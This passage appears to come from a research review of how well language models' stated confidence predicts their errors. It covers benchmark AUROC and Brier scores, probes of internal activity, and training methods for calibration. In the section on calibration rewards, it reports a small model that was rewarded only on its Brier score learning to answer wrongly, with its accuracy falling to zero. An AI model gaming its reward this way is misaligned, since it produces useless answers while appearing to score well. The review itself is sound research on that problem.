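| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 80.0% | 0.633 | 72.5% | 0.738 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 65.3% | 0.628 | 50.8% | 0.580 |

On MedQA, both models' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones much better than a constant rating would. The ratings were least informative on GPQA, the hardest exam, though this may be partly due to the scoring. When a program matched each model's reasoning to the nearest option, Claude was right on 51% of the GPQA questions. When the researchers instead matched its written answers by spelling and took the majority of four answers, it was right on 70%. Some of the apparent errors were therefore probably matching errors, which no confidence rating could predict.

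The result for Gemini on MedQA also depends on the set-up. When another model proposed the possible answers and a third judged them, the AUROC of Gemini's confidence fell to 0.59, while Claude's stayed at 0.76. An AUROC therefore applies to a model on one task under one procedure, and may not hold under a different procedure even on the same exam.

### The strongest results from 2026

*EarthRecord*, published in November 2026, provides the best recent evidence against a universal default. In it, AI agents answer questions about four decades of satellite images, and each run ends with an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1.

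| Model | AUROC | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Runs at 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 45.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 89.1% |

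All six models were more confident on average when they were right, and the stated confidence of the four strongest separated right answers from wrong ones well. When Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did state a confidence of 0.9 or more, they were right every time. Gemini 3 Flash looks much more like the models of 2023. It stated 0.9 or more in nine runs out of ten and was right in 85% of those runs.

The same table also supports Lee's claim about traits. GPT-6.1 Sol was more confident when wrong (0.80) than Sonnet 5.5 was when right (0.71). If a system sent only answers with confidence below 0.75 to human reviewers, they would probably check many of Sonnet's correct answers and never see many of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors. Confidence can thus identify the model and still separate right from wrong answers within each model. Each model needs its own threshold, set using checked answers from the same task.

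*ConfidenceBench* (2026) allows a direct comparison between models' stated confidence and a constant. A model that always stated its own accuracy, a, would have a Brier score of a(1 − a), the best that any constant can achieve (lower is better). The last column shows this score, which was calculated for this report from the published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Best constant |
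|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three models did much better than a constant, so their percentages contained information about individual answers. A well-chosen constant would have done as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and considerably better than Flash-Lite. Small models also did poorly on mathematics in *When Words Fall Short* (2026), where the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.64 for GPT-5 mini and 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

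Even a strong model can badly misjudge how often it will succeed on unfamiliar work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its estimates had a Brier score of 0.351 (lower is better), whereas a constant estimate of 10.3% would have scored 0.09.

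The estimates still ranked the problems to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.714. That figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.9. If the ranking is real, the estimates could help someone choose which conjectures to try first.

### Changing the wording and the scale

Minor changes to a prompt's wording have little effect on stated confidence. Xia and colleagues tested ten versions of an instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the model's answer kept the same meaning, the standard deviation of its confidence across the versions was only 1 to 2 points. The versions all asked for confidence in much the same way, so the test doesn't show the effect of asking for it in a different form.

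The form of the answer can greatly affect the confidence a model states. In one part of Lee's study, the models divided 100% among three possible authors for each text instead of choosing one and rating the choice. DeepSeek V4's answers had an average entropy of 1.11 bits (three equal shares would give 1.58), so its largest share averaged at most about 73%. When it rated a single choice, its mean confidence was 88%. GPT-4o's largest share averaged at most 62%, compared with a confidence of 86% for a single choice. Dividing the percentages made both models look less certain about the same texts, but it didn't make them more accurate.

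In one experiment, Dai and Wang raised the lower end of the scale to 60, so that 60 meant no confidence at all and 100 was still the top. A model that would answer 75 on the usual scale should then answer 90, and one that would answer 90 should answer 96. The models adjusted too little, and their answers stayed clustered near the top. If a model answers 90 on both scales out of habit, that answer means 90% confidence on the usual scale but 75% on the new one.

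They also compared scales from 0–5 to 0–100 and found that 0–20 worked best. Their measure of quality, *meta-d′*, compares the share of right answers that get high confidence with the share of wrong answers that do, after converting both to standard deviations of a normal curve. If 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones got high confidence, meta-d′ would be 2. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised it from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.42 to 1.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The coarsest scale, 0–5, was the worst for every model.

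The improvement is small, and some of it may come from the cut-off for "high" confidence. The researchers counted values above 90% or above 95% of the range as high. On a 0–10 scale, only a 10 meets either cut-off, whereas on a 0–100 scale, a common answer of 95 counts as high under the 90% cut-off but not the 95% one. The score can therefore change with where a model's most common values fall on the scale, even if its ranking of answers stays the same. Comparing the scales by AUROC, which needs no cut-off, would show whether the 0–20 scale draws out more information or only shifts the recurring values relative to the cut-off.

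## Models that detect their errors internally but state a constant

Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model that accepts images and text, states almost the same confidence whether it is nearly always right or mostly wrong. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, showed it 100 photographs of food and asked it to pick the dish from four options and state its confidence. The test used the original photographs and 18 degraded sets, covering six kinds of damage (such as blur, glare and low light) at three strengths each. Average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even in the darkest, where only 22% of the answers were right.

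Ferdous averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each answer. In most conditions, this average separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99, while the AUROC of the stated confidence was usually close to chance. A model that states a constant confidence may therefore still have information about its errors.

The figures are less reliable than they look, because each condition had only about 100 photographs and the model made few mistakes in most conditions.

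| Condition | Wrong answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The 0.92 for the original photographs depends on a single mistake. The result for glare is better evidence because it is based on 13 mistakes. In severe low light, where the model made by far the most mistakes, its token probabilities were no better than its stated confidence. A photograph that dark is close to an empty input. Accuracy fell by 0.77, but neither measure fell by more than 0.06.

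The prompt may also have contributed to the constant. Ferdous chose it after trying three versions on five photographs, and it included worked examples that the model could have imitated. Ferdous says other prompts need testing before anyone can draw a general conclusion.

### Training Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions, although only 57.2% were right. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.554 for this confidence. The spread of probabilities for the first token of the answer scored 0.701, and a probe trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.805.

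Cacioli then tried to train the model to state a more useful number, under a plan registered in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 other questions ten times. Each training example paired the model's most common answer with a confidence that rose in steps from 5% if none of the ten answers were right to 95% if all of them were.

Cacioli calls this target the model's self-consistency, but it is based on a count of right answers, which requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be consistent but still get a target of 5%. The training therefore gave the model information it couldn't have got by comparing its own answers.

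The registered version of the training failed. It used only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This filter removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets, so almost all the remaining targets were high. AUROC fell to 0.509, and the share of near-maximum confidence answers rose slightly, to 98.4%.

After seeing this, Cacioli trained a second version on all 2,000 questions, and it ranked errors better, with AUROC rising to 0.774. A control with the same targets shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the match between questions and targets. But the second version had two defaults instead of one, stating only 5% or 95%, about equally often. Both values were too extreme, since it was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77.1% of those it rated at 95%.

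Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. The filtered version, trained only on right answers, lost 7.6 points, so training on wrong answers does not seem to explain the drop. The second version is also exploratory, since Cacioli designed it after the first had failed, and nobody has repeated it.

### Error detection or question difficulty

Other studies have found that probes detect errors better than stated confidence does. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the probes' AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 higher on recall and logical reasoning. However, a probe may succeed only because it picks out hard questions, which a person could do by reading them.

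*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing a probe with predictions from features of the prompt, including the question's category. The model's internal activity improved the prediction of correctness by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that internal activity early in the reasoning added little across questions once difficulty was known. But it could separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty alone can't do. The internal signal therefore seems to contain some information about particular answers, but a probe's overall AUROC overstates how much.

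Even if a model has internal information about its errors, that information may have little influence on the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for two directions in the internal activity of Qwen-2.5-7B, one that predicts accuracy and one that predicts stated confidence. The two were nearly at right angles, so moving along one would barely change the position along the other.

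### Locating the parts that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, tried to find the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They used two open models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models answered a factual question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

The number a model writes doesn't respond smoothly to small internal changes, so the researchers used a measure that does. They took the model's average raw score for a set of high numbers (70 to 99) and subtracted its average for a set of low numbers (0 to 30). Changes in this gap correlated with changes in the stated confidence at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

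Next, they made pairs of prompts, one with the model's own wrong answer and the other with the right answer in its place. They kept the pairs in which the right answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, and looked for the internal connections responsible. For each connection, they multiplied how much its signal differed between the two prompts by how sensitive the confidence gap was to that signal. A connection with a large product probably helps to raise confidence.

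To check the result, they kept only the highest-scoring connections. The top 3,000, less than 0.6% of the total, reproduced about 70% or more of the effect, and keeping more raised the figure above 85%. Removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and often at least eight of the top ten were the same across question sets.

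The researchers then computed the average difference in the top ten components' activity between the two kinds of prompt, and subtracted a fraction of it while the model was rating its confidence. On one set of questions about obscure facts, subtracting half the difference cut Qwen's calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 and its Brier score from 0.430 to 0.130.

Most of that improvement seems to come from lowering the average stated confidence. When the researchers subtracted 80% of the difference, the calibration error and the Brier score were both 0.170. A model that was right 17% of the time and always stated zero would get the same scores. If 17% was Qwen's accuracy, a constant confidence of 17% would have had a Brier score of 0.141, so the best intervention was only slightly better than a well-chosen constant. The paper reports no AUROC. In the four cases it compares, a standard correction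 that adjusts the stated numbers without changing their order had a lower calibration error than the best intervention.

The most informative part of the study is a control on the swapped answers. Qwen had said that Henry Feilden's occupation was "architect", and the researchers tried four kinds of replacement for that answer.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in the confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
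| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd. The components therefore raise confidence in the answer the model gave, whether or not it is true. This applies only to the cases the researchers selected, in which the right answer had lowered confidence. In other cases the right answer raised confidence, and the top ten components were entirely different, so the models may have a separate mechanism that responds to whether an answer is true.

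A simpler experiment also found that models favour their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. Stated confidence was 18.1 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. Presenting answers as the user's reduced calibration error by 17.9 points, almost exactly as much as it reduced confidence, so this remedy also seems to work mainly by lowering average confidence.

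### Confidence as commitment

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) proposes that stated confidence mostly reflects whether the model will stand by its answer, rather than whether the answer is correct.

Eight models, including GPT-4o, answered questions and rated their confidence without being told what would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the stated confidence predicted this choice and how well it predicted correctness. Averaged over all models, question sets and prompts, the AUROC was 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

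The same gap would appear if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness and the model withheld every answer rated below some threshold. Confidence would then predict the choice to answer or withhold perfectly, and correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, what remained still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

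The argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness. This is plausible for those four models, whose token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80 at predicting correctness, while their stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68. It is doubtful for reasoning models, because their stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

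Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activity just after it had answered, before any mention of withholding the answer. The probes predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the activity along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answers. In an earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues similarly changed how often Gemma 3 27B declined to answer by altering its internal confidence.

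Even a probe trained to detect correctness may partly track the model's commitment to an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and held it fixed as the conversation continued. The probe's readings moved with the answer that the model kept.

Gemma 4 31B is an unusually clear example of a default that depends on the format. When asked for a number on one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time. When it chose from ten phrases instead, its confidence on the same questions varied and was related to whether it later withheld the answer. The model could therefore express information in phrases that was missing from its numerical answers.

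### Training as a cause

Developers usually train models further on human preferences. A *reward model* learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers that express doubt, the language model will learn to avoid expressing it.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) provided early evidence of a bias against hedging. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86, so scores did not simply rise with certainty. Human raters were also biased against hedging but showed no preference for emphasis.

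In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score to two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. Reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher confidence, even when people had rejected the answer. Language models trained on preferences also stated high confidence more often than their earlier versions, which used more of the scale.

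*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the accuracy of newer reward models still fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty.

Preference training probably isn't the only cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared their six models with earlier versions that had only learned to predict text, and asked them all for a percentage for each of four possible answers. All six models had a higher calibration error after further training, but the earlier versions already had errors between 0.17 and 0.52. The further training also included other methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

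Gemma 3 4B's error rose from 0.46 to 0.71. One answer in four was right, so if the model was overconfident throughout, an error of 0.71 implies an average confidence of about 96% in each of the four answers.

A bias against doubt could also favour small standard deviations, because a narrow spread looks more certain than a wide one. None of these experiments tested that.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

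One remedy is to reward the model for accurate confidence, but a model rewarded for nothing else can learn to answer wrongly. If it always answers wrongly and states zero confidence, it gets a perfect Brier score. When *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained the small model Qwen 2.5 3B only to minimise its Brier score, the model's accuracy fell to zero.

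A better reward combines the two goals:

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p². The model can therefore gain only by becoming more accurate or by stating its confidence more accurately.

In the same study, a reward for correctness alone left AUROC at 0.51 on one set of questions. Two rewards that included the Brier penalty improved the ranking of errors, raising AUROC to 0.64 and 0.77. But the version that reached 0.77 answered 53% of the questions correctly, compared with 63% for the other two.

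Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why a default can survive such training. The model learns only from the numbers it tries. The push towards a particular value is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability that the model states that value, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it, and J is the average reward over all values. If a model states 30% confidence only once in a thousand answers, the push towards 30% is tiny even when it would be far better than the usual value. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a confidence below 50% before training.

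Their remedy is to show the model examples of the whole scale before applying the combined reward. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's correctness. For example, if 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. They use equal numbers of examples for each target value.

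On eight mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.72 before training, 0.82 with the combined reward and 0.86 with the examples first. The rise to 0.82 is hard to reconcile with the paper's training curves, in which the reward lowered the calibration error without raising AUROC. Calibration error can improve while AUROC worsens, most clearly with the examples alone. On eight benchmarks outside mathematics, they nearly halved the calibration error, from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

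If a model's stated confidence has a lower Brier score than the best constant, it does more than match the average success rate. The table compares the two scores for Wang and colleagues' results and two other studies. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state calibrated confidence in its answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used four calibration rewards on a 7-billion-parameter agent that predicted whether it would complete a task. The last column was calculated for this report from the published success rates.

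| Training | Brier score before | Brier score after | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* | 0.504 | 0.166 | 0.230 |
| *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 | 0.054 |
| The same agent, early steps | 0.229 | 0.137 to 0.157 | 0.161 |
| Wang and colleagues, reward only, mathematics | 0.332 | 0.144 | 0.226 |
| Reward only, other subjects | 0.452 | 0.311 | 0.246 |
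| Examples first, mathematics | 0.332 | 0.128 | 0.220 |
| Examples first, other subjects | 0.452 | 0.232 | 0.248 |

The agent's score over all steps improved about fivefold, but stating the same value at every step would have scored nearly as well, because the agent had mostly learned that it rarely succeeds. Its ranking improved somewhat, and AUROC on the early steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10. Wang and colleagues' reward worked well on mathematics, which the model was trained on, but did worse than a constant on other subjects unless the model had seen the examples first.

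Leng and colleagues changed the reward model instead, training it to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Language models trained with it had a lower calibration error and a higher AUROC than those trained with the original reward model, so the ranking of answers by confidence also improved.

### Matching words to the model's own disagreement

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models without an answer key. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many of the others each answer was compatible with. They then added a phrase to each answer to match that count, from "impossible" to "certain", and trained the model on the results.

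They scored how closely the phrases matched this agreement, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Three models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training, and 0.71 to 0.79 after learning to work the phrases into their sentences. The phrases therefore responded much more to differences between questions, but accuracy fell by up to 3.6 points in the model tested on three question sets.

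The study doesn't show whether the phrases ranked errors better. This kind of training can teach a model to state uncertainty that already appears in its answers, but it can't reveal mistakes the model makes consistently, so a model that repeats a popular misconception every time will learn to call it certain.

### From percentages to standard deviations

Most of the evidence about internal activity comes from open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model examined in these studies is Gemma 4 31B. For GPT-4o, Kumaran could use only token probabilities, which predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence did.

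These experiments also concern the probability that an answer is right, whereas a standard deviation describes how large the error might be. A model could have an internal signal that its predicted correlation is unreliable but none that shows whether the error is closer to 0.1 or 0.5. The closest evidence on error size is the prior built from GPT-4o's token probabilities, which was also too narrow until the researchers tuned its width.

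One could test this on an open model by giving it the correlation prompt and training a probe to predict the size of each error. If the probe ranked the errors of new pairs much better than the stated σ did, and better than a prediction from the column descriptions alone, the model would have information about its errors that its σ leaves out.
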